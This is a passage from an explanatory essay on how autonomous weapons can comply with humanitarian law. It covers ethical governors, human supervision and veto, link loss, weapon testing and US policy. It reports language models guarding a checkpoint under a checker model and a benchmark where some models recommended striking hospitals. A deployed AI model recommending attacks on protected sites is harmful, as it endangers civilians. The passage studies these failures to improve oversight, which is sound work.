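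Later researchers used proofs instead of simulations. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes earlier work in which two of its authors proved that the software controlling an autonomous vehicle never carries out a plan it "knows" to be unethical, unless it has no ethical plan to choose. A proof covers every situation in the model, which no set of simulations can do. For a weapon, designers could also remove the exception, because holding fire is nearly always an available plan. But the guarantee covers only plans that the software has identified as unethical. If the software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, the weapon can destroy the bus without violating the theorem.

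Kwik and colleagues have sketched a system that would cover the whole of targeting, from choosing a target to assessing the result. They write the proportionality rule as a formula, in which an attack is lawful only if

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the point at which harm becomes excessive. People would score many possible outcomes for harm and advantage, and a learning program would use their scores to predict the scores of new ones. Separate, readable rules would then apply the legal tests. This is a sensible division, because a lawyer can inspect the rules even if nobody can inspect the learning program. But the lawyer could confirm only that a ratio of 0.4 is below a limit of 0.5, and not that 0.4 was the right figure. Kwik and colleagues give no value for *p*, and they present a design, not a system they have built or tested.

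A small choice in the code can settle a legal question. Kwik and colleagues' formula for minimising harm, for example, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose, with invented scores, that one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, while another has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.25, so the program picks the first attack, which does twice the harm. In the formula's defence, commanders may consider military success when they decide which precautions are feasible. But the extra harm is hard to justify if the smaller advantage would have been enough for the mission.

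The newest attempts use large language models, which can take their rules in ordinary English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets rules for a model that guards a checkpoint, and a second model checks its decisions. The guard model may not use violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. If there are suspected noncombatants present, it may only observe and report. An operator's instructions cannot override these rules. Programmers no longer have to turn "hostile intent" into a number, but the model still has to decide what evidence confirms it.

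*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models follow international humanitarian law. The researchers gave nine models 136 written scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three other language models marked the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal constraint applied. The worst, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, complied in 31.0%, and in only 7.5% after the researchers compressed it heavily.

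The small models matter because a weapon without a radio link has to carry its software on board. They sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals and gave no sign of having identified the buildings as protected. Disproportionate force was the most common violation overall, at 38%, and the strongest models also misjudged proportionality in close cases. Models that identified more of the legal constraints generally broke fewer of them, which suggests that failing to identify a rule was a bigger problem than ignoring it. The scores should be read with some caution because all three models that did the marking were among the nine tested. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, so the figures describe the models of that time.

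The US military research agency DARPA runs a programme called *ASIMOV*, which aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024).

### Could machines comply better than soldiers?

Arkin built the governor because soldiers often behave badly under stress. Routledge, which published his book on the subject, says robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach in the future. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, which is sceptical of the governor, accepts that robots might one day be statistically "better" soldiers, but asks whether AI could help to abolish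 war instead.

Machines don't panic or take revenge, and an army can accept losing one, so programmers can program it to wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. This could prevent crimes of rage and some mistakes made out of fear, but not crimes that commanders order. If a commander sets a target profile that covers every adult man in a village, the machine will carry out an order that a soldier might refuse.

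There is little evidence yet for a general comparison between machines and people. Li and colleagues compared models with one another, not with officers, so the 92.0% result does not show whether a trained officer would have done better on the same checklists. Arkin's simulation had no human competitor either, and it supplied the target identifications, which soldiers find difficult to make. The claim is most plausible for narrow tasks such as recognising a submarine, where people and machines can work from the same data and somebody can check the answers, and least plausible for cases like the man digging beside the road.

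A lower average error rate could also hide a new danger, which is that every copy of a program can make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers misidentify 2 vehicles in 100 and a program misidentifies 1. If the program's mistakes all involve one model of school bus, every copy will attack those buses until somebody notices. Soldiers' mistakes are more varied, and one soldier may correct another.

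Software that can only block attacks can improve compliance even if its judgement is no better than a soldier's. When a person chooses the target and a governor can veto the strike, a correct veto prevents a violation, and if the governor misses one, the person's decision stands. Arkin also wanted the system to message military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. The arrangement could still fail if soldiers grew careless because they trusted the veto to catch their errors. A good record of vetoing strikes also wouldn't show that an army could trust the same software to choose targets alone.

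## What can a tether or a human supervisor add?

People set every programmed limit before activation, so a limit can respond to a later change only if somebody foresaw that kind of change and the weapon can sense it. A tether lets a person respond to other changes too. If refugees enter the valley half an hour after launch and someone in a village phones to report it, a commander with a link can call off the radar-hunting weapon even if its own sensors can't detect the refugees.

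Article 57(2)(b) requires an unlawful attack to be cancelled or suspended. For a person to do that, someone has to learn that circumstances have changed, and someone has to be able to stop the weapon. A tether may make both possible or only one.

### Monitoring, approval, veto and recall

Monitoring means a person receives information from the weapon, such as its position or a picture from its sensors. If the link only sends information, the commander may learn that the attack should stop but be unable to stop it. Any breach of the law would then lie in the earlier choice to launch this weapon when one that could be stopped was available.

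Recall ends the mission. It can work even when nobody can see the weapon's camera feed, so it is useful for responding to news that affects the whole operation, such as a ceasefire or the surrender of a garrison. It does not help when the danger is to a bus that only the weapon's camera has picked up.

Approval and veto both apply to single strikes, but delay matters more for a veto because the weapon strikes unless stopped. Boulanin and colleagues, in their joint study with the Red Cross, put the time between a person's decision and the weapon's response at milliseconds to minutes. A veto that takes a minute to arrive is too late if the weapon strikes within seconds of finding a target. A late approval only postpones the strike, though the person may have approved it using outdated information.

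The link can also give the supervisor different powers at different times. A weapon may need less supervision on its way to the valley than when it is armed and searching there.

### Matching the level of control to the mission

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control once proposed that every commander should have full awareness of the target area, a standard that would have ruled out weapons as old as the catapult. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 paper for the same group, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single formula suits every weapon. They reject both uniformly strict rules and the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control when they plan the attack. In their view, human control should prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, ensure that somebody can be held responsible, and keep decisions about life and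 property with a moral agent.

They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and say where each would be acceptable.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as the default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere, as the default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the strike | Against targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
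| L4 | The weapon selects and strikes, but a supervisor can override it | Only in defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets |
| L5 | The weapon selects and strikes with no human involvement after activation | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. The exceptions would be "if-then" rules that set the level of control according to the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would each count in favour of L1 or L2.

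Only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous in the sense used here, so this scheme would in effect confine autonomous weapons to defence. The radar-hunting weapon would not be allowed to choose targets in the valley, because it loiters and looks for radars that nobody has located. Even in an empty desert, a person would have to approve each strike on people or crewed vehicles, since an enemy soldier there may be wounded or trying to surrender.

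Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for weapons that look like L5 but attack only what a person has already identified. For example, they treat it as L1 when an operator fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile when it searches a designated box for its own targets. An earlier version had only this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser.

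Varying the level with the mission makes sense, but whether a weapon attacks or defends is a poor guide to how much it endangers civilians. A gun that protects a base in a city fires over houses, while a weapon that hunts submarines in deep water endangers hardly any civilians. Yet only the gun could operate at L4. The exception has a military reason, since a defensive system may have to fire faster than people can react, but Article 49 applies the same rules to attacks in offence and defence.

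The scale also ranks weapons by who makes the final decision, which is a poor guide to how well that person can judge. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people only approve the machine's choices without scrutiny, a weapon at L2 or L3 may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs a working link, enough time, enough information, training and the authority to stop the weapon. To illustrate the limit on time with invented figures, suppose that 20 apparent threats approach a warship within 60 seconds and its supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge each one. The supervisor can judge only 6, leaving 14 unjudged. If every shot needs approval, the ship will not defend itself against those 14, but if the supervisor has only a veto, it will fire at all 14, including any that are friendly aircraft.

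Four supervisors could in principle judge all 20 threats, because they would have 240 seconds between them for 200 seconds of work. One supervisor could spend three seconds on each, but might then only be agreeing with the computer. A programmed limit may help more. If 15 of the threats are moving faster than any crewed aircraft could, software can deal with those and leave five for the supervisor, who can judge them in 50 seconds. Switching off the whole system takes one decision, however many threats there are, so a supervisor too slow to veto individual shots may still be able to stop the firing when an airliner appears.

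Extra staff are expensive. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, found that one person cannot effectively watch a robot, its surroundings and its targets at once. They proposed a formula for the number of people needed:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

Ten aircraft with one payload each would need 21 people, with one for each aircraft, one for each payload, and a safety officer. This removes much of the reduction in personnel that armies hope to get from autonomy.

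Supervisors need information that lets them check the software's judgement. A supervisor who sees a video of the target can notice children beside it, but one who sees only a symbol marked "vehicle" has to trust the software that put it there. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to have access to the weapon's sources of information in a form people can understand, along with the reasons for its choices. They concede that deep neural networks, already the best classifiers in 2019, mostly could not provide such reasons. An interface can at least show how accurate its information is likely to be, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest using colours to do this.

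Ford named a skilled operator as a precondition of control, but skills fade without practice. John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wants operators to know the weapon's limits, learn from experience when to trust it, and prepare for rare cases. Without proper training, an operator is just "a warm body at the system's control station". Operators also need the authority to stop a strike themselves, because permission from a distant headquarters may come too late.

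Even a supervisor who has all this may stop paying attention. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and when something goes wrong they may not understand the situation in time to act. Boulanin and colleagues link this problem to the 2003 shootdowns by American Patriot batteries. They report that people stay more alert when they are doing the searching themselves, and conclude that it may be better to keep targeting under direct human control except where human reactions are too slow.

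### Will the supervisor disagree with the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine has given no warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. When a suggestion was marked as coming from AI, people were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that supervisors may fail to veto mistaken strikes, because vetoing a strike takes more effort than letting it go ahead. Designers could reduce this risk by making approval take as much work as refusal.

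Most such experiments do not involve soldiers or weapons, and the results depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, experts were doing the kind of task they do at work. Some other studies of experts doing familiar tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in the remaining studies. Many of the other participants were paid online workers who judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend, and who had little reason to check the machine's advice. Their results probably exaggerate how prone a trained crew would be to automation bias.

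*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more direct test. In a survey experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point each tried to identify a military target. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched its reliability.

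Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Of the cadets invited, 44.6% volunteered, and they took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. It tested whether they would accept doubtful advice, but was too short to test whether they would still be paying attention in the sixth hour of a watch.

More accurate weapons may make supervision worse. A research review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a weapon is wrong only once in a thousand strikes, its supervisor may stop checking and miss the error.

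People also sometimes reject a machine's correct judgement. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A supervisor who could only stop strikes could not have made this mistake, because the crew's error was to fire. That is a good reason to let supervisors of an offensive weapon block its targets but not add new ones. In missile defence, however, blocking a shot by mistake can also cost lives.

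### When the link is lost

Terrain, a fault or enemy jamming may cut the link. The weapon's response to losing the link is itself a programmed limit, which people have to choose before activation.

If the weapon deactivates itself, the attack is over. No rule of IHL requires an army to continue an attack, so this is usually the safest choice legally. The commander must still consider where the weapon will come down, because one that crashes or destroys itself over a village can kill people. The military disadvantage is that an enemy can save the radar by jamming the link.

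A weapon that returns to base also ends the attack, provided it holds its fire on the way. The army gets the weapon back, but the weapon stays in the air unsupervised for longer. A weapon could also hold its fire briefly, then return to base if the link doesn't recover. This fits the wording of Article 57(2)(b) well, since holding fire suspends the attack and returning to base cancels it.

If the weapon continues its attack within its programmed limits after losing the link, nobody can stop it. The commander should choose this option only if it would have been lawful to launch the weapon without a link, in the same place and for the same length of time. In the valley, a commander who was relying on the link to watch for refugees could not choose it. A commander attacking warships in an area without merchant shipping might be able to, particularly if losing the link also shortened the mission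 and reduced the number of permitted targets.

Boulanin and colleagues say users should plan for the enemy to jam the link. A commander who expects jamming must therefore account for it when assessing the attack before launch. The link may fail just when refugees appear, so it makes the attack safer only if the weapon's default behavior when the link is lost is also safe.

### Speed, cost and concealment

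Armed forces object that tethers take away much of what makes autonomy useful. Bradley Boyd, a former US Army officer who worked on military AI at the Pentagon, writes that humans can be "the chokepoint preventing decisive speed to defeat the enemy" (in Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, 2025). Links also cost money, an enemy can jam them, and a submarine that makes contact may reveal its position.

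Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes the case in more detail in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His example is a bomb that flies to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. If a person had to approve each strike, the bomb would need 40 operators. Work fears that such a rule would lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. He also points out that, according to one analysis, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes.

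The need for 40 operators is a good reason not to require approval for every submunition, but a weak reason not to supervise a long search. A person has already chosen the group of vehicles that the submunitions will attack, and little can change in the few seconds before impact. The circling weapon, however, searches for two hours, and one operator could recall it. Article 57 already requires commanders to choose means that minimise civilian harm, so the burden of supervision would not by itself excuse using an unguided weapon instead.

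Another of Work's examples supports tethers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders worried that it might strike the wrong targets, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link could have solved the problem, Work writes, but would have made the weapon more expensive and more vulnerable. The weapon never entered service. The Pentagon evidently preferred to do without it rather than let it search without a link.

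The need for concealment is a stronger objection, though it applies more to some links than to others. A weapon that sends back pictures has to transmit, which can reveal its position. A submarine that only listens could obey a recall order after a ceasefire without giving itself away, but its commander would still not know what it was about to attack.

Ariel Conn proposes dealing with weapons that are out of contact or too numerous to watch by looking at their whole life, because people have the most control when they decide to build the weapons, design them, test them and train their users. Examining these stages helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, as logs and training records do after an air crash. But if refugees arrive at the target years later, the designer cannot cancel the attack. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement at earlier stages cannot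 replace control when the weapon is used.

### Does the law require a tether?

In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Cherry and Johnson, two officers at the Stockton Center, argue that existing law and responsible state practice already provide enough control. They use "command and control" in the military sense, for the authority that a properly appointed commander exercises over forces, and describe how the US targeting process applies it. The commander sets objectives, and staff check that each proposed target is lawful, compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm. The commander then approves or rejects the attack, a unit carries it out, and staff assess the result. Rules of engagement can also restrict a weapon's targets, range, time in the area and munitions.

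Most of these checks come before launch. Cherry and Johnson accept that the commander's duty continues throughout the mission, and that approval is valid only while the attack remains proportionate. If new information about civilians arrives, commanders have to act on it, but they may be unable to if they have no link to the weapon.

Cherry and Johnson nevertheless do not ask for a link in every case. The defence analyst Paul Scharre suggests that the duty to take all feasible precautions could mean keeping a human in or on the loop whenever possible. Cherry and Johnson reply that the same argument would apply to any weapon that extra safeguards might improve. They are right that autonomous weapons are not a special case, since the duty of precaution applies to every weapon, but this does not mean that commanders may leave out a feasible safeguard. They also see no legal objection to letting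 the weapon assess what is feasible, if the commander is reasonably certain that it can.

The CNAS principles are similar. They call for a responsible human chain of command and reserve the decision to start an attack for people. Those people must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then finish the attack without further oversight. Control in or on the loop is "discretionary, not mandatory", and depends on the time and area involved. Commanders must take "appropriate action" if they get evidence that a weapon is not behaving as it should. Without a link to the weapon, they may only be able to hold back further launches. They must also investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

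Boulanin and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the same law. To them, supervision with the power to intervene seems necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" environments. The two positions partly overlap, because Cherry and Johnson accept that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon when an available human-controlled weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces.

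IHL does not require a tether for every weapon. No article of the Protocol mentions one, and artillery shells are lawful although nobody can recall them. A tether is a possible precaution, which becomes compulsory in a particular attack if it is feasible and would help to avoid civilian harm. Whether an attack meets those conditions depends on whether the facts might change before the strike, whether a person with a link to the weapon could learn of the change and act in time, and how much military disadvantage the link would cause the attacker.

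CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and attacked only submarines, so a link would have done little to protect civilians. A link to the 40 submunitions would do just as little, because nobody could use it in time. In the valley, the facts can easily change within two hours, and a supervisor with a link could act on a report of refugees. If the army has a version of the weapon with a link, a commander needs a good military reason to send the version without one.

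## How can a weapon's compliance be established before it is used?

A commander who launches a weapon without a link has to rely on what others learned about it beforehand, and so does a supervisor with a link whenever the weapon strikes too fast to veto. Schuller's test of reasonable predictability also requires evidence for the prediction. A state's main chance to collect and judge that evidence is the weapon review that Article 36 requires.

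### How a review proceeds

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, so each state sets its own. Suppose an army wants to buy the radar-hunting weapon. Its reviewers, typically lawyers advised by engineers and test staff, first need to know which radars the weapon is meant to hunt, who will operate it, and whether it will fly alone or in groups. They also need a description of the expected environment, including any civilian objects that give off similar signals. Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that missiles that home in on radar emissions may also strike civilian radar stations.

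The reviewers then compare the weapon with the law. Some bans, such as the one on chemical weapons, apply however accurate the weapon is. Others, such as the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, depend on how the weapon performs. Nobody can examine every possible misuse, so the ICRC asks reviewers to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use.

The performance evidence should show how the weapon fails as well as how often. A weapon that destroys 95 radars in 100 flights may have failed five times because its sensor did not work in rain, which may harm nobody, or because its software classified an airport's radar as military.

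Reviewers can attach restrictions to their approval, such as limiting the weapon to open country, forbidding its use near airports, or requiring operators to pass a course first. These restrictions work only if they reach the commander, through a manual, training or a programmed limit. An army that later wants to use the weapon in a city should go back to the reviewers, because they have not assessed it for cities.

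A weapon must also go back for review if a change, such as a new target profile, alters its function or effects. A new paint scheme would not require another review. Software updates are harder to classify, because an update meant to improve recognition at night may also change what the weapon does by day.

Published counts have generally found fewer than about 20 states with a review procedure, although the Protocol has 174 parties. The United States, which is not a party, also reviews its weapons. The true number of states with a procedure may be higher, because Article 36 does not require states to announce their reviews or publish the results. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a review was thorough. States also disagree about what existing law requires, so two of them could examine the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Partly because of this disagreement,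 the ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for international limits.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can put an upper limit on a weapon's likely error rate, though they cannot prove that it never makes mistakes. Suppose a weapon makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

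After *n* trials without an error, the upper limit *p* is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. If testers see a single error, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit. Even an error rate just under 0.1% could mean almost 20 mistaken strikes if an army's weapons examined 20,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign.

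The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same lorry, filmed on one afternoon, are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever helps the software recognise the lorry in the first frame will help in the rest.

The limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the testers divide their 300 trials equally among ten kinds of weather and terrain, including snow. The full set gives good evidence about the average error rate across those conditions, but the 30 trials in snow only rule out an error rate above about 10% there. A commander who launches the weapon in a snowstorm cannot rely on the 1% figure. The mix of objects matters too. The program that worked well at the front line flagged more civilian vehicles than military ones in a busy district.

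Testers cannot randomly sample some of the conditions a weapon will meet in war, because an enemy looks for situations in which the weapon fails and creates them on purpose. The error rate in battle may therefore be far above the average in tests. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

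Live trials are expensive, especially if each one destroys the weapon. Simulation makes 3,000 trials affordable, but a simulated valley contains only what its programmers thought to include. Testers can check the simulation against a smaller number of real flights, and should trust it less in conditions that those flights didn't cover.

A clean test record is also much better evidence that a weapon complies with the rule of distinction than that it complies with the rule of proportionality, because testers have no agreed answers on proportionality to check the weapon against.

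### Opaque models, learning and swarms

Engineers who understand how a weapon works can often predict its behaviour in untested conditions. If a fuse responds only to weight, they don't have to test it with every make of lorry. They cannot reason this way about a large neural network whose workings they cannot interpret, so they rely much more on trials.

Trials can mislead engineers. Suppose that every military radar in the training pictures and the tests stood beside a camouflage net. The software may have learned to recognise nets instead of radars. It could pass 3,000 trials without an error and then attack a farmer's shed with a net over it. If the engineers could read the software's rule, they would notice the mistake without running any trials. Because they can't, they have to guess which details might be misleading the software and vary each of them.

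Learning after activation causes a different problem, because test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. If engineers change only how a weapon plans its route, they may be able to show that its target recognition is unaffected and repeat only a sample of the old tests. They cannot do this for a weapon that alters its own target recognition on patrol, like Schuller's submarine. An army can avoid the problem by letting the weapon collect data during missions and learn from it only at base, where testers can examine each new version before release. The weapon then adapts more slowly, and the testers have more work.

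Swarms greatly increase the number of situations to test. If each of 20 aircraft can be searching, attacking or returning, the swarm has 3^20 possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion, without counting differences in weather or enemy action. Testing the aircraft one at a time would miss behaviour that arises only between them. For example, if each aircraft treats a neighbour's attack as a sign that targets are close, one mistaken match could draw in all the others. The errors would then not be independent, so the simple calculation from clean trials would not apply.

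### Is an unpredictable weapon unlawful in itself?

The ICRC concludes that such weapons are likely to be indiscriminate by nature. A user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects, so using it would be "tantamount to blind firing".

The ICRC says that any prediction about a complex swarm would have to rest on probabilities tied to the expected inputs. It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. This conclusion needs more support, because commanders already rely on probabilities when they use artillery. Gunners know how widely shells scatter around their aim point, but not where each one will land. The better objection to swarms is that perhaps nobody has measured their probabilities under realistic conditions, as gunners have done many times for the scatter of shells.

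Wood argues that critics apply the wrong standard, because the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, not how much the weapons can discern. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody considers it unlawful for that reason. An autonomous weapon's failings therefore limit where a commander may send it, and the commander has to ask whether it is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

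The same reasoning applies to wounded soldiers. IHL judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it expects more of infantry clearing a trench than of the crew of a fast aircraft passing over it. Wood would likewise judge the use of an autonomous weapon by the weapon's distance from the fighting and the quality of its sensors. That seems fair when no better weapon is available. It is less persuasive if the army chose a weapon with poor sensors over one that could have recognised the wounded, because the duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapon.

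Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise uniforms reliably but weapons less so, and would probably shoot three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone would be lawful, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal because the drone would do less harm.

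One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone singles them out. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone, and that the attacker directs it at the command centre, just as he would the bomb. This reply depends on treating the whole mission as one attack on a building. On the ICRC's reading, each time the drone selects and engages a person counts as a separate attack, so a shot at a cleaner looks like an attack directed at a civilian. Still, it would be strange if a law meant to protect civilians favoured a bomb that kills ten of them over a drone that kills four.

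But the example works only because the attacker already knows roughly how many civilians the drone will shoot. To estimate that, somebody must have tested the drone in buildings where people were doing ordinary things, such as carrying mops and answering telephones. If the drone's software changed during the mission, nobody could give the attacker that estimate, and the attacker could not compare the drone with the bomb.

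The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature applies to the weapon itself, so Wood is also too quick to say that distinction concerns attacks and not weapons. A weapon that nobody could aim in any of its expected uses would fail its review before a commander had chosen a mission. Wood acknowledges the related rule in Article 51(4) but denies that autonomous weapons in general break it, and the ICRC does not claim that they all do.

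There is still dispute over how much ignorance about a weapon's behavior makes it unlawful everywhere. The ICRC's argument is strong for a weapon that changes its own target recognition after activation. It is weaker for an opaque program that stays fixed and has been thoroughly tested in a simple environment such as deep water, because testers can know how often the program is wrong even if they can't explain each result. States are now negotiating over proposals to ban unpredictable weapons outright.

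### Checking again after the weapon enters service

In a 2017 chapter on command responsibility, US law professor Peter Margulies argues for "dynamic diligence", a standard that requires diligence to continue once armed forces are using the weapon. Commanders would have to keep adjusting how people and the weapon interact, periodically reassess whether the weapon still complies with IHL, and adapt the limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm. The duty would fall on a command structure staffed with people who understand the weapon and its weaknesses.

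This suits software better than a single approval does. If the radar-hunting weapon starts approaching civilian radars after an update, its commander could confine it to a smaller area, require approval for each strike, or ground it until testers find the cause. Records from service also cover conditions that testers did not think of.

However, monitoring may detect an error only after people have died. Suppose a weapon with a 1% error rate in tests has a 5% rate in a new district. The chance that it makes no errors in its first 20 strikes there is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It would take 59 strikes for the chance of at least one error to reach 95%, and someone would still have to visit the site or study pictures to find out what the weapon had hit. Near misses are a better source of evidence, since a supervisor who vetoes a strike on a school bus has found the same fault without a death. But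 supervisors cannot get this evidence in time from a weapon that is out of contact for months. Dynamic diligence can therefore add to testing before use but cannot make up for poor testing.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has one of the most detailed published policies on these questions. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

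*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the term "appropriate" in the directive has no agreed definition. The United States said in 2016 that it had kept the term vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. A commander could therefore comply by exercising judgment before launch, which is close to Schuller's position.

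The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They must show that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that failures are unlikely, and that any failure would have limited consequences. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. The directive does not set a maximum error rate, so officials must decide how many trials are enough.

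Weapons under the strictest part of the policy also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before armed forces receive the weapon, according to an account of the 2023 changes by the Department of Defense. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the head of acquisition for the second. The legal review is a separate requirement.

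Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior approval. They include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can be unclear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks. Scouts saw the formation 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is uncertain whether it is still attacking the group that the operator selected.

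The 2023 version of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense reports that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, so the review had no track record for at least the policy's first seven years. Officials can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when the pressure to accept weak test evidence is likely to be greatest. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

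On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers will find that hard to establish, because tests without failures support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. The order also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI.

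The new directive was due by 3 September and was still pending in July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 rules described here may no longer be in force.

Congress may write parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Margulies's commanders would need those records for their reassessments. The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would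 cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

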